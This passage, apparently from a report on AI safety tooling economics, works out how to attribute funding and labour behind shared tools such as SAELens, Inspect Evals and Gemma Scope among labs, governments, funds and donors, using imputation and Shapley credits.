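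One request on Manifund shows how hard it can be to tell a lab's money from a donor's. Lin and his colleagues asked for funds to generate 40 million "feature dashboards", pages that show what each part of Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope responds to. All of it would pay for computing. Nanda, who works for Google DeepMind, had suggested the request and expected to fund at least part of it. His ledger has no matching entry, and the request doesn't give the amount. When Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, asked for more detail, Lin said he had kept the request short in case Google DeepMind didn't want the details made public.

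Google DeepMind may therefore have known about the arrangement, but that doesn't mean it paid. If charitable donors paid for the dashboards, their money made the lab's release more useful, and the cost should be attributed to them rather than to the lab.

### Inspect Evals

The records are much better for Inspect Evals because Arcadia Impact published the project's budget when it asked for money. For September to November 2025, it expected £53,000 from its contract with UK AISI. It wanted £90,000 in total and sought the remaining £37,000 or so ($50,000) from Manifund.

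Arcadia asked the institute to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from 1.5. It got enough for 1.2, and attributed the shortfall to budget constraints and a new requirement to include 20% value added tax in the contract. It estimated that answering most fault reports and proposed changes on time would take at least 68 hours of engineering work, and it expected to have fewer than 45.

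Manifund's regrantors provided the $50,000. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, offered $10,000 from his budget, and Nanda's ledger records a contribution of $19,703. Other people must have given the remaining amount, about $20,300. Hobbhahn and Nanda both thought a larger funder should take over in the long term.

The British government therefore supplied about 59% of the quarter's budget and Manifund's donors about 41%. Arcadia valued the work it had delivered earlier at about £110,000. If UK AISI paid for all of that work, the government's share rises to roughly four fifths of the total up to November. That estimate is probably too high, because Arcadia also paid some contractors from its own budget and didn't publish how much.

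An estimator should also count only what Arcadia could spend on the suite, since value added tax goes back to the government. The £53,000 Arcadia reports seems to exclude this tax, but the estimator should check before comparing it with the contract's value in government spending data.

### Lab employees who allocate grants

A researcher who looked up Nanda's job could easily mistakenly record his grants to TransformerLens and Inspect Evals as money from Google DeepMind. Manifund defines regranting as a model in which a donor delegates a budget to individuals, who then decide on the grants, so the person who chooses which tool to fund is usually spending someone else's money.

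The deposits in Nanda's ledger total $656,619 and the grants total $587,394. The difference, $69,225, matches the balance on the page. An account called "Manifund Bank" supplied $627,617 of the deposits, two donors listed only by a code gave $29,000, and two one-dollar tips make up the rest. Both coded donations arrived after the grants to TransformerLens, SAELens and Inspect Evals, so essentially all the money for those grants came from Manifund Bank, and Nanda couldn't have withdrawn it for himself.

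The ledger doesn't list who put money into Manifund Bank. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of funders, AISTOF has several donors and makes some of its grants through Manifund. The money behind one of Nanda's grants could therefore pass through two intermediaries before it reaches a tool. Nothing in these records suggests that Google DeepMind contributed. The money should count as nonprofit supply from unknown donors.

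There is a case for giving the regrantor credit. Nanda explained on Manifund that he had asked the researcher to apply for funding for SAELens and related projects, and he then provided the full $6,800. Without him, the donor's money might have gone to something other than an interpretability library. But choosing a grant takes hours, while the grant may pay for months of work. An estimator can credit the money to the donor and record the regrantor's hours as personal-capacity work, unless the employer assigned them.

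The distinction will soon be harder to draw. In its appeal for 2026, Manifund wrote that many of its best regrantors have been lab employees who had good judgement but little money available to give. It now wants them to fund part of their own budgets. A single grant on a regrantor's page could then combine the employee's money with other people's.

Suppose a lab employee has a budget of $100,000. The employee put in $40,000, the lab added $20,000 to match part of that gift, and Manifund's donors gave the other $40,000. If the employee grants $10,000 to a library, $4,000 counts as the employee's own giving, $2,000 as the lab's and $4,000 as the donors'. The employee's $4,000 fits best with volunteer work, because both are given in a personal capacity, though a table should list money and unpaid work separately.

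A gift that an employee makes from their salary does not count as the lab's contribution, because the lab paid that salary for other work and received that work. The same reasoning applies to code that employees write in the evening.

### Dividing a fund among its donors

Foreign aid statisticians have a standard method for this problem. Governments give money to multilateral agencies, such as the World Bank's fund for poor countries, which then spend it in many places. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compiles aid statistics, estimates how much of each government's contribution reached each recipient. It multiplies the government's contribution to an agency's core budget in a given year by the percentage of the agency's spending that went to the recipient that year. The result is called imputed aid because no one can observe which government's money went where.

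The same idea works for a charitable fund. If the fund gives G(i) to tool i, and donor k contributed C(k) to the fund's general budget, the imputed funding from that donor is

$$F(i,k) = G(i) \times \frac{C(k)}{\sum_j C(j)}$$

This differs slightly from the OECD's calculation, which starts from the donor's contribution. The two methods give the same answer if the fund spends exactly what it receives in a year. If a fund receives $10 million, spends $8 million and gives $90,000 to a tool, the OECD's method imputes a total of $112,500 to the donors, more than the tool received. The amounts from the formula above always add up to the grant, so it is better for measuring who supplied a particular tool.

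When a government gives an agency money earmarked for a purpose, the OECD counts it as the government's own aid to that purpose and leaves it out of the general pool. An estimator should treat earmarked money the same way.

In an invented example, a fund receives $6 million from a foundation, $3 million from a frontier lab and $1 million from individuals. It gives $90,000 to the maintainer of a library. The imputed amounts depend on whether the lab attached conditions:

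| | Foundation | Frontier lab | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conditions | $54,000 | $27,000 | $9,000 |
| Lab's $3 million earmarked for other work | $77,100 | $0 | $12,900 |
| $90,000 of the lab's money earmarked for the maintainer | $0 | $90,000 | $0 |

The lab's share of this grant can thus range from nothing to all of it, although the lab gave the fund the same amount in each case. A fund's annual report may list its donors without mentioning earmarks, so an estimator has to ask whether any donations were earmarked.

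The method gives a range for LTFF's $50,000 grant to Meyer. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the fund's income in 2022, according to an earlier payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), and that share of the grant is $22,500. But the fund had only about $993,000 in reserve on 3 July 2023 and had been spending around $1 million a month, so money that arrived in 2022 probably didn't pay for a grant made in August 2023. Around that time, Open Philanthropy was adding two dollars for each dollar from small donors, up to a limit. If matched donations paid for the grant, Open Philanthropy's part was about $33,300.

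Open Philanthropy itself got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Tracing the funding back to them wouldn't change the estimate much, because Open Philanthropy counts as a nonprofit and the fund's other donors were probably mostly foundations and individuals. Imputation takes a lot of work, so it makes sense to reserve it for funds that mix money from different groups, especially labs and governments.

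#### Counting each dollar once

Imputation also helps prevent double counting. If a foundation gives $10,000 to a fund, the fund gives it to a fiscal sponsor, and the sponsor pays a project's engineer, the same money appears in three sets of accounts, and adding up the payments would give $30,000.

G-FINDER, a long-running survey of funding for research into neglected diseases, faces the same problem because many of the funders it tracks give money to intermediaries that pass it on. It counts the money once, under the original funder, and leaves the intermediary's onward grants out of the total. The equivalent for safety tools is to count only the payment that reaches the tool and divide it among the original donors.

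The *AI safety funder bulletin* says that its table may count some money twice, for example when AISTOF makes grants through Manifund, but that this shouldn't change the overall picture much. That is reasonable for the whole field, since Manifund moved only about $6 million, or 1%, of the roughly $550 million in the bulletin's 2025 figures. But double counting could seriously distort the estimate for a single tool. If an estimator recorded the $50,000 for Inspect Evals once under Manifund and again under Manifund's donors, the donors' share of that quarter's budget would rise from 41% to 58%.

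Intermediaries also have costs. Manifund asks donors to its regranting programme to contribute 5% to its operations. That money pays for a useful service, but it doesn't reach a tool, so it shouldn't count towards the tool's funding.

#### Grants without names

Some payments cannot be traced. LTFF paid out $5.36 million between May 2023 and March 2024. In that period, 25 grantees, who received $790,251, asked the fund to leave their names out of its report, and another 13, who received $529,819, asked it not to report their grants at all. Together they received about a quarter of the total. One anonymous grant of $275,000 was for an "AI interpretability research platform", which could well be shared safety infrastructure.

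Guessing who received an anonymous grant would be unreliable, and unfair to people who asked for privacy. It is better to ask developers whether they have non-public funding and let them answer in broad terms, such as "mostly from nonprofits". Zhang, who wrote most of the payout report, has become somewhat less keen on anonymous grants and suspects that some people request them only because public funding can be annoying.

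LTFF is closing. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, counts more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. LTFF's replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, will keep using the public grants database, but according to the bulletin, LTFF hadn't published a payout report for a long time. Anyone studying LTFF's later grants to tools should copy the database entries and ask the former managers about the gaps while they still remember.

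### The objection that money is fungible

Money is fungible, so a condition on how a fund spends a lab's money may have no effect. Suppose a lab gives a fund $3 million for biosecurity, and the fund would have spent that much on biosecurity anyway. The lab's money then frees $3 million of the fund's other money for everything else, including software, so treating the lab's share of the maintainer's grant as zero would be misleading.

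Let E be the amount the lab earmarked, B the amount the fund would have spent on the same purpose without the condition, and U the money from other donors. If B is smaller than E, only B of the lab's money acts like a general donation. If B is larger, all of it does. The lab's imputed share of a grant G is therefore

$$G \times \frac{\min(E,B)}{U + \min(E,B)}$$

In the invented fund, G is $90,000, E is $3 million and U is $7 million.

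| Biosecurity spending without the condition | Lab's share of the maintainer's grant |
|---|---|
| $0 | $0 |
| $1 million | $11,250 |
| $3 million or more | $27,000 |

The objection is sound, but B is a guess about what would have happened, and only the fund's managers are in a position to make it. They may also have a reason to guess high or low, depending on whether they want the lab's money to look influential.

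Caleb Parikh, then one of LTFF's managers, worried about fungibility when the AI company Conjecture applied for $72,827 to run a workshop in Japan. In his notes, published by Bergal and colleagues, he wrote that an organisation with flexible funding has a reason to request money for its most attractive project and spend what it saves on something less valuable. He treated the grant as about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been, but that discount also reflected his doubts about Conjecture's leadership and about whether the workshop needed the money.

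Fungibility also affects direct payments to tools. Staff at UK AISI use Inspect Evals, and the institute might have provided more money itself if Manifund's donors hadn't. If so, the donors saved the British government £37,000 and added nothing to the suite. Arcadia, however, expected that without the $50,000 it would cut either its engineers, which would have halted most reviews and fixes, or its managers. This prediction is fairly believable, even though an applicant has reason to describe the alternative as bad, because the institute had just turned down a request for more capacity.

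An estimate of who supplied a tool should normally be based on financial records of who paid, how much, and under what conditions. What would have happened without that money is a separate question, which matters more to a funder deciding where to give next. For a large fund that mixes lab money with other money, it helps to report the result both with and without the earmarks.

### Funds that pool lab and charitable money

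The AI Safety Fund is an example of a mixed fund. It has more than $10 million, and according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the money came from four companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum, an industry body founded by those four companies, doesn't say how much each donor gave.

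Without the amount each donor gave, the companies' share could be almost anything. An equal split among the eight donors would give the companies 50%, or 37.5% for frontier labs if Microsoft counts as another kind of company, but there is no good reason to expect that the donors gave equal amounts. An estimator should put the fund's grants in a "mixed" category and show the lowest and highest possible shares for labs.

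Classifying the fund by its manager would be worse. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran the fund until the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum then took over. The fund would therefore appear to move from a nonprofit to a body founded by AI companies, although the money came from the same donors. Someone searching carelessly could also confuse the Meridian Institute with Meridian Labs, the organisation that now develops Petri.

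The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 organisations that received more than $5 million between them. Several of the funded projects could produce tools that others can use, such as Apollo Research's monitors for detecting scheming by AI agents and a benchmark from Nemesys Insights. Whether they count as shared safety infrastructure depends on what the grantees release, so a grant for a benchmark that stays private wouldn't count.

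The Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched in July 2025, is larger and involves more groups. UK AISI puts its total funding at £27 million. Its supporters include government bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and charitable funders such as Schmidt Sciences. AISTOF also contributes, so tracing the project's grants to their original sources would require dividing them among its supporters and then dividing AISTOF's share among its own donors. It would be a mistake to credit all the funding to the British government because UK AISI runs the programme, or to AI labs because two of them joined.

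### Investments and wealth from lab shares

A lab can also invest in a company that builds safety tools. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, from the interpretability startup Goodfire, lists Anthropic among the investors in a $50 million funding round led by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, but doesn't give the amount Anthropic invested. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the investment reflected a belief that mechanistic interpretability is among the best ways to make AI systems understandable and steerable.

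Anthropic received shares in Goodfire for its money, though Amodei's reason for investing sounds like a donor's. If Anthropic paid a fair price, it gave up nothing at the time, and it will profit if Goodfire does well. Goodfire planned to spend the money on research and on Ember, a platform it was developing with customers. Researchers may benefit from both, but that doesn't make the whole investment a contribution to shared infrastructure.

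Counting some of the money as lab supply would be justified if Goodfire spent part of it on free tools. If a lab provided 2% of a startup's funding round, and the startup spent $500,000 of that round on a free library, the lab's imputed share would be $10,000. A main estimate should still credit that $10,000 to the startup, because the startup chose to release the library. A lab would have a stronger claim to credit if it accepted worse terms than other investors in exchange for a promise of free tools.

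Donors whose wealth includes lab shares are a bigger problem because they fund so much of the field. Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic Ventures) also invested. Tallinn funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Moskovitz and Tuna are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, and Schmidt and his wife fund Schmidt Sciences. According to the bulletin, these three organizations and Macroscopic Ventures gave about $475 million of the roughly $550 million that the listed funders donated in 2025.

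Owning shares in a lab doesn't make a donor a lab. Counting these shareholders as labs would wrongly attribute more than four fifths of that money to labs. Anthropic doesn't choose these grants, and it loses no money when a shareholder sells shares and donates the proceeds. Much of the wealth also came from outside AI companies. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, but people don't describe Coefficient Giving's grants as gifts from Meta.

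Funders' shares in AI labs still matter for resilience and independence. A collapse in the value of AI companies could hurt several of these funders at once, and a donor who owns part of a lab might be reluctant to fund tools that expose that lab's failures. An estimator can add a column for known lab shareholdings without changing who gets credit for the grant.

The OpenAI Foundation is the hardest case to classify. It is a nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it. An OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs the foundation's work on AI resilience, which includes the safety of AI models. There is a good argument for treating the foundation as part of the lab, because the people who direct its grants can also influence what OpenAI does. The argument against is that the foundation's money can't go back to shareholders, and that it may fund things the company wouldn't.

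It seems best to list a foundation linked to a lab on its own line, label it as such, and show the labs' share with and without it.

| Source of the money | Who gets credit in the main estimate | What could justify counting it as lab supply |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's budget that a lab employee allocates | The donor | The lab put money into the budget |
| Lab employee's own gift | The employee, in a personal capacity | The lab matched the gift, but only for the matching part |
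| AI Safety Fund | Mixed, with a range | Records of what each lab gave |
| Lab's investment in a startup | The startup | The lab accepted worse terms in return for free tools |
| Foundation of someone who owns lab shares | The foundation | The lab had a say in the grants |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its own line | The foundation controls the lab |

The last row could soon matter more than the others. The bulletin records no AI safety grants from the OpenAI Foundation in 2025 but estimates $250 million for 2026, about 14% of what it expects all the listed funders to give. The estimate is rough, and only a small part of the money may reach research tools because the foundation's resilience work also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend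 to give across all causes. If a little of that went to software for safety researchers, the labs' measured share would depend heavily on how the estimator classifies donors whose money comes from lab stock.

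## Combining the measures into one estimate

Once each tool has a weight and each supplier has an attribution share, the share formula needs only multiplication and addition. But the records are consistent with several sets of weights and of shares, and a supplier's total can change a lot depending on which ones the estimator picks.

Suppose shared safety infrastructure consisted of just three tools. Tool A is a code library that many other packages depend on. Frontier lab employees wrote half of it in their own time, and a nonprofit's staff wrote the rest. Tool B is an evaluation suite. A government institute's staff did 60% of the work, a lab employee did 10% in their own time, and nobody can identify who did the remaining 30%. Tool C is a newer library with a popular paper. Lab employees wrote all of it, 60% as part of their jobs and 40% in their own time.

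| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight based on dependencies | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weight based on citations | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Labs' share if any lab tie counts | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Labs' share if only paid lab work counts | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

With dependency weights, and counting any tie to a lab, the labs' total is

$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 1.0 = 0.39$$

Repeating the calculation for the other combinations gives:

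| | Any lab tie | Only paid lab work |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency weights | 39% | 6% |
| Citation weights | 67% | 30% |

Someone with accurate facts about the tools could therefore claim that labs supply two-thirds of the infrastructure, or hardly any of it.

### Which choice matters most

Counting any tie to a lab, rather than only paid work, raises the labs' total by 33 percentage points under dependency weights and 37 under citation weights. Switching from dependency to citation weights raises it by 28 points if any tie counts and 24 if only paid work does. The tie rule therefore matters more in this example. But the weights still have a large relative effect when only paid work counts, because switching to citations makes the labs' total five times as large.

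A different set of tools could reverse the order. For any set, each tool's contribution to the tie rule's effect is the tool's weight times the gap between the labs' highest and lowest shares of it. Under dependency weights, A accounts for 25 of the 33 points, so an estimator with limited time should first ask A's developers whether their employers assigned the work. If half of the lab employees' work on A was assigned, the labs' paid total would rise from 6% to 18.5%. The same finding for B would add only two points.

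The average of the four figures is 35.5%. Averaging helps when several measurements of the same quantity contain separate errors, but whether to count an engineer's hobby is a choice about what to measure, not a measurement error. A reader who sees only 35.5% can't tell that the labs may have paid for as little as 6%. The average also depends on how many variants the estimator includes. If a search of full texts produced the same weights as the citations, adding it would raise the average to 39.8% without adding any information about the labs.

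The argument for averaging only the weights is stronger, since dependents and citations are both imperfect measures of use. An equal mix would give the labs 18% for paid work. Both figures are still worth publishing, because the gap between them is informative. In this example, the gap comes from C, which researchers cite much more often than they build on.

The main estimate counts only paid work, so the labs' result here is 6% to 30%, depending on the weights.

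### Gemma Scope and the tools around it

The formula also gives every tool a separate weight, which makes little sense when tools are useful mainly in combination. For example, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope's trained components, while independent builders supplied the SAELens library that loads them and the Neuronpedia site for browsing them.

The components in the paper by Lieberum and colleagues are clearly Google DeepMind's work. All ten authors worked there, and their contribution statement, which covers the training, the evaluations and the code behind both, names no one else. In the announcement, they put the computing at about 15% of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B, one of the language models that the components describe.

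The outside help is also well documented. The paper thanks Joseph Bloom, Johnny Lin and Curt Tigges for helping create the Neuronpedia demo, tools such as feature dashboards, and teaching materials. Credit for the demo is less clear. Google's landing page for the second release describes the demo as made by Neuronpedia, but the byline on the first demo, Google DeepMind's *Exploring Gemma Scope* (2024), belongs to the lab's own interpretability team. Most likely the lab's researchers wrote at least some of the text and Neuronpedia's developers built the page, but a script that checked only the byline would miss the developers.

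Two Google model cards, *gemma-scope-9b-pt-att* from the first release and *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* from the second, give sample code that loads the components with SAELens. A Hugging Face employee added the tag that lists SAELens as the library for Lieberum and colleagues' release on the day it was announced. The tag alone would be weak evidence of what Google intended, but the sample code is strong evidence.

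Researchers could have managed without SAELens, but with more work. Google DeepMind links to its own tutorial notebooks and to Mishax, a tool it built to expose the activations inside Gemma models. A sparse autoencoder is also simple. It multiplies the activations by one matrix, sets small values to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A good programmer could probably write a basic loader in a day, but it would be wasteful for hundreds of researchers to each spend a day doing so.

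The website was useful but not essential. According to a notice posted when Google DeepMind's second demo went up, the components were complete and ready to use, while Neuronpedia expected to finish uploading data and labels by 26 January 2026. On 28 January, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) gave a new expected date of 14 February. Researchers could load the components in the meantime, but they lacked part of a searchable catalogue of more than 64 million features across ten models, which few of them could have produced on their own.

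### The Shapley value

The Shapley value is a way to divide credit among parties whose contributions depend on one another. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician, proposed it in 1953. Imagine the parties arriving one at a time. Each gets credit for the value it adds to what is already there, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders of arrival:

$$\phi(k) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{r} \left[ v(P(r,k) \cup \{k\}) - v(P(r,k)) \right]$$

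Here n is the number of parties, r runs over the n! orders in which they could arrive, P(r,k) is the set of parties that arrive before party k in order r, and v is the value of a set of parties working together.

For a simplified version of Gemma Scope, suppose the components and the library together are worth 60 to researchers, and adding the site makes 100. Every other combination is worth 0. Three parties can arrive in six orders:

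| Order of arrival | Components | Library | Site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, library, site | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Library, components, site | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Components, site, library | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Site, components, library | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Library, site, components | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Site, library, components | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **43.3** | **43.3** | **13.3** |

Splitting the first 60 between the two parties needed to produce it, and the other 40 among all three, gives the same result. The components and the library each get 43.3 (30 plus 13.3), and the site gets 13.3. The credits always add up to the full value because each row starts at 0 and ends at 100.

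Another method credits each party with what researchers would lose without it. Removing either the components or the library would destroy all 100, and removing the site would destroy 40, so the credits are 100, 100 and 40, which sum to 240. Each figure correctly measures the loss if that one party withdrew. The figures should not be added up or read as shares, because Google DeepMind and the makers of SAELens could each claim the entire value of the same research.

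Averaging over orders also keeps the result from depending on when each part happened to be released. Neuronpedia and SAELens both existed before the first Gemma Scope release, so using the actual order would give all 100 to the components, which came last. That seems unfair to the people who had already built the other two parts.

An estimator can enter the combination in the share formula as one tool, with the Shapley credits as its attribution shares. If the combination has a weight of 0.2, the labs get 0.2 × 43.3%, or 8.7 percentage points. The weight should cover only the papers that used the tools together. If 100 papers use SAELens and 40 of them load Gemma Scope, those 40 count towards the combination and the other 60 towards SAELens or other combinations.

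### Objections to the Shapley credits

The values are guesses. Nobody has measured how much Gemma Scope would be worth without Neuronpedia, and averaging over orders makes the result look more precise than the inputs. Whoever makes the estimate could ask researchers which of their results they could have got without each part. Comparing use of the second release before and after Neuronpedia finished its delayed upload might also show how much the site added. That comparison would be rough, because use of a new release tends to grow anyway and many of the dashboards were already up.

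Someone else might also have built a missing part. A value of 0 for the components without the library is probably too low, since Google has its own tutorials and a loader needs little code. If the components are instead worth 30 alone and 50 with the site, and the other values are unchanged, the library's credit falls by half, to 21.7, and the components' credit rises to 61.7.

This adjustment can go too far. If two teams release equally good libraries, researchers lose nothing when only one library disappears. Crediting each team with what would be lost without its library therefore gives both teams zero, even though researchers need one of the libraries. The Shapley value is better here because it credits both teams. If the components and either library are worth 100 together, the components get 66.7 and each library gets 16.7. A hypothetical library that nobody wrote should get no credit,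 because its would-be authors supplied nothing.

The list of parties can matter as much as the values. Chanin and colleagues say that SAELens and Neuronpedia belong to the same organisation, Decode. If the two count as one party, neither Decode nor Google DeepMind can produce anything alone, so each gets 50.

Adding a funder changes the result in the other direction. According to Manifund, Bloom also used the Manifund grant for SAELens to partner with DeepMind on Gemma Scope. If the library would not exist without that grant, treating Manifund as a fourth party gives 30 each to the components, the library and the funder, and 10 to the site.

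| Change to the example | Components | Library | Site | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 43.3 | 13.3 | – |
| Components useful without the library | 61.7 | 21.7 | 16.7 | – |
| Library and site count as one party | 50 | 50 together | | – |
| Library's funder counts as a party | 30 | 30 | 10 | 30 |

Google DeepMind loses 13.3 points in the last row because that row includes a funder for the library but not for the components, which Google paid for itself. The assumption behind the row is also doubtful, because Bloom had already worked independently for six months when he got the grant and might have carried on without it, perhaps more slowly. Separate calculations for programmers and funders would be better, because they would avoid dividing credit between the grant and the work it paid for.

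The list also has no natural limit, because counting every influence would eventually include most of the field. Neuronpedia began in 2023 with data and code from OpenAI's Superalignment initiative, according to Lin. For the second Gemma Scope release, Google DeepMind adapted code by the researcher Leo Gao and trained a type of component that Anthropic's researchers had introduced. A workable rule is to list only the parts that researchers use together today, and to record the sources of earlier ideas without giving them a share.

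Finally, Shapley credits, like weights based on use, don't account for the resources that went into each contribution. In the original example, the components and the library get equal credit, although the components took far more computing.

Given these problems, Shapley credits are best kept for the few combinations whose parts come from different groups of suppliers. An estimator should calculate them under at least two sets of values and publish the values with the results.

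### A reporting standard

Most of the errors in these estimates come from an unstated choice or from putting two different things into one number. A published estimate can avoid them by including the following:

| What to publish | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| A fixed list of tools and a cut-off date | Choosing tools after seeing the result, or combining an old author list with a new owner |
| Separate figures for labour, money and ownership | Counting the same work under its programmer, its payer and its owner |
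| An "unknown" category | Assuming that people without a known employer are volunteers, or leaving them out and inflating everyone else's share |
| Personal-capacity work on its own line | Treating hobbies as lab supply, or hiding them among other volunteers' work |
| Direct and imputed funding side by side | Missing lab money that arrives through a fund, or counting it twice |
| A range for each share, with the rules behind both ends | Mistaking one convention for the only answer |

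#### The list and the date

Whoever makes the estimate should publish the list of tools before calculating any shares. Otherwise, adding one popular lab release could raise the labs' total, and readers could not tell whether it was included for that reason.

The date matters because even simple facts about a tool change. The citation in the SAELens documentation lists Bloom, Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin. The package page, SAE Lens' *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, lists Bloom and Chanin as the maintainers, while the post by Chanin and colleagues mentions only Chanin as actively developing the library. The repository's address has also changed. The first Gemma Scope model card links to Bloom's personal GitHub account, and the current documentation links to Decode's. All of these records may have been correct when written, so an estimator should save a dated copy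 of each page.

#### Labour, with the unknown part visible

Reporting personal-capacity work separately settles much of the disagreement in the three-tool example. The full result for labour is:

| Supplier | Dependency weights | Citation weights |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs, paid work | 6% | 30% |
| Lab employees, in a personal capacity | 33% | 37% |
| Nonprofits | 25% | 15% |
| Governments | 24% | 12% |
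| Unknown | 12% | 6% |

The estimator can publish without first settling which lab ties should count. A reader who thinks any tie should count can add the first two lines and get 39% or 67%, and a reader who disagrees can use the first line alone.

The last line gives the limits. If all the unidentified work on B were paid lab work, the labs' paid share would rise from 6% to 18% under dependency weights and from 30% to 36% under citation weights. Combining these ranges into "6% to 36%" would be accurate but less useful, because readers couldn't tell that the choice of weights causes more of the uncertainty than the missing names do. The ranges show what the share would be under stated rules. They are not confidence intervals, so it would be wrong to say that the true figure has a 95% chance of falling inside them.

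Personal-capacity entries also need a note about the evidence. Work with no good evidence either way belongs under "unknown", with the employer's name attached so the entry is easy to correct later.

#### Money and ownership

Funding should have its own table in a single currency, because dollars and hours can't be meaningfully added. The table should have separate columns for direct and imputed funding, each with its own total. For the invented $90,000 grant to a library's maintainer, with no conditions on the donations, the direct column would list $90,000 for the fund, and the imputed column would list $54,000 for the foundation, $27,000 for the lab and $9,000 for individuals.

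The funding table should list donated computing separately, with a note on how the estimator priced it. Google DeepMind published the amount of computing behind the first Gemma Scope but not what it cost the company. The market price for that much computing could be well above what Google spent, and the choice between the two might affect the total more than any cash grant in the table.

Ownership is best recorded in a dated list. The entry for Neuronpedia would name Decode as the organisation that runs the site and Ashgro Inc as the fiscal sponsor that Decode identifies as its host. Neither name shows who wrote the code. The list should also include the licence, which determines what other people can do with the resource if the owner loses interest. The licence needs checking because published sources can list different ones. On the day Gemma Scope was announced, its release page listed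 a licence that forbids commercial use, while the paper lists one that allows it. The page later changed to match the paper.

### Formats that could carry the data

No existing format appears to cover everything in this standard, but several cover parts of it. The Citation File Format is a short text file that developers put in a repository to tell users how to cite the software. It can list each author's affiliation and permanent identifier, and the software's version number and release date. SAELens's suggested citation includes only the year of these details, so adopting the format would help. But the file describes authors at one release, and has no fields for funders or for how much each person did.

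CodeMeta, a shared vocabulary for describing software, is a better fit. Its machine-readable records can name authors, contributors, maintainers, funders, grants and the copyright holder, so they separate labour, money and ownership much as the standard requires. But they don't record how to divide credit among the people and organisations listed.

The Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), which many journals use, can classify the kinds of work. Its 14 roles include software, supervision, resources and obtaining funding, and authors can mark a contribution as lead, equal or supporting. Most of the contribution statement in the Gemma Scope paper would fit these roles fairly easily. The computing would not, because the company supplied it and CRediT describes what individuals did. CRediT also has no obvious role for maintenance after publication, because it covers the work behind a paper.

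Katz and Smith's credit maps, which divide 100% of the credit for a product, could supply the missing percentages. CNCF's public list shows how to record employers with dates. None of these appears to have a standard field for whether someone worked in a personal capacity, or for money imputed to a fund's donors.

The most practical option is probably to use CodeMeta for the basic facts and add one table, with a row for each supplier's contribution to each tool in each period. Each row would give the kind of contribution, the amount and unit, whether the work was paid, the source of the information and the date someone last checked it. Thirty tools might need a few hundred rows, which one person could maintain in a spreadsheet. Developers could correct their own entries, and anyone who preferred different weights or a different tie rule could recalculate the shares without collecting the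 records again.
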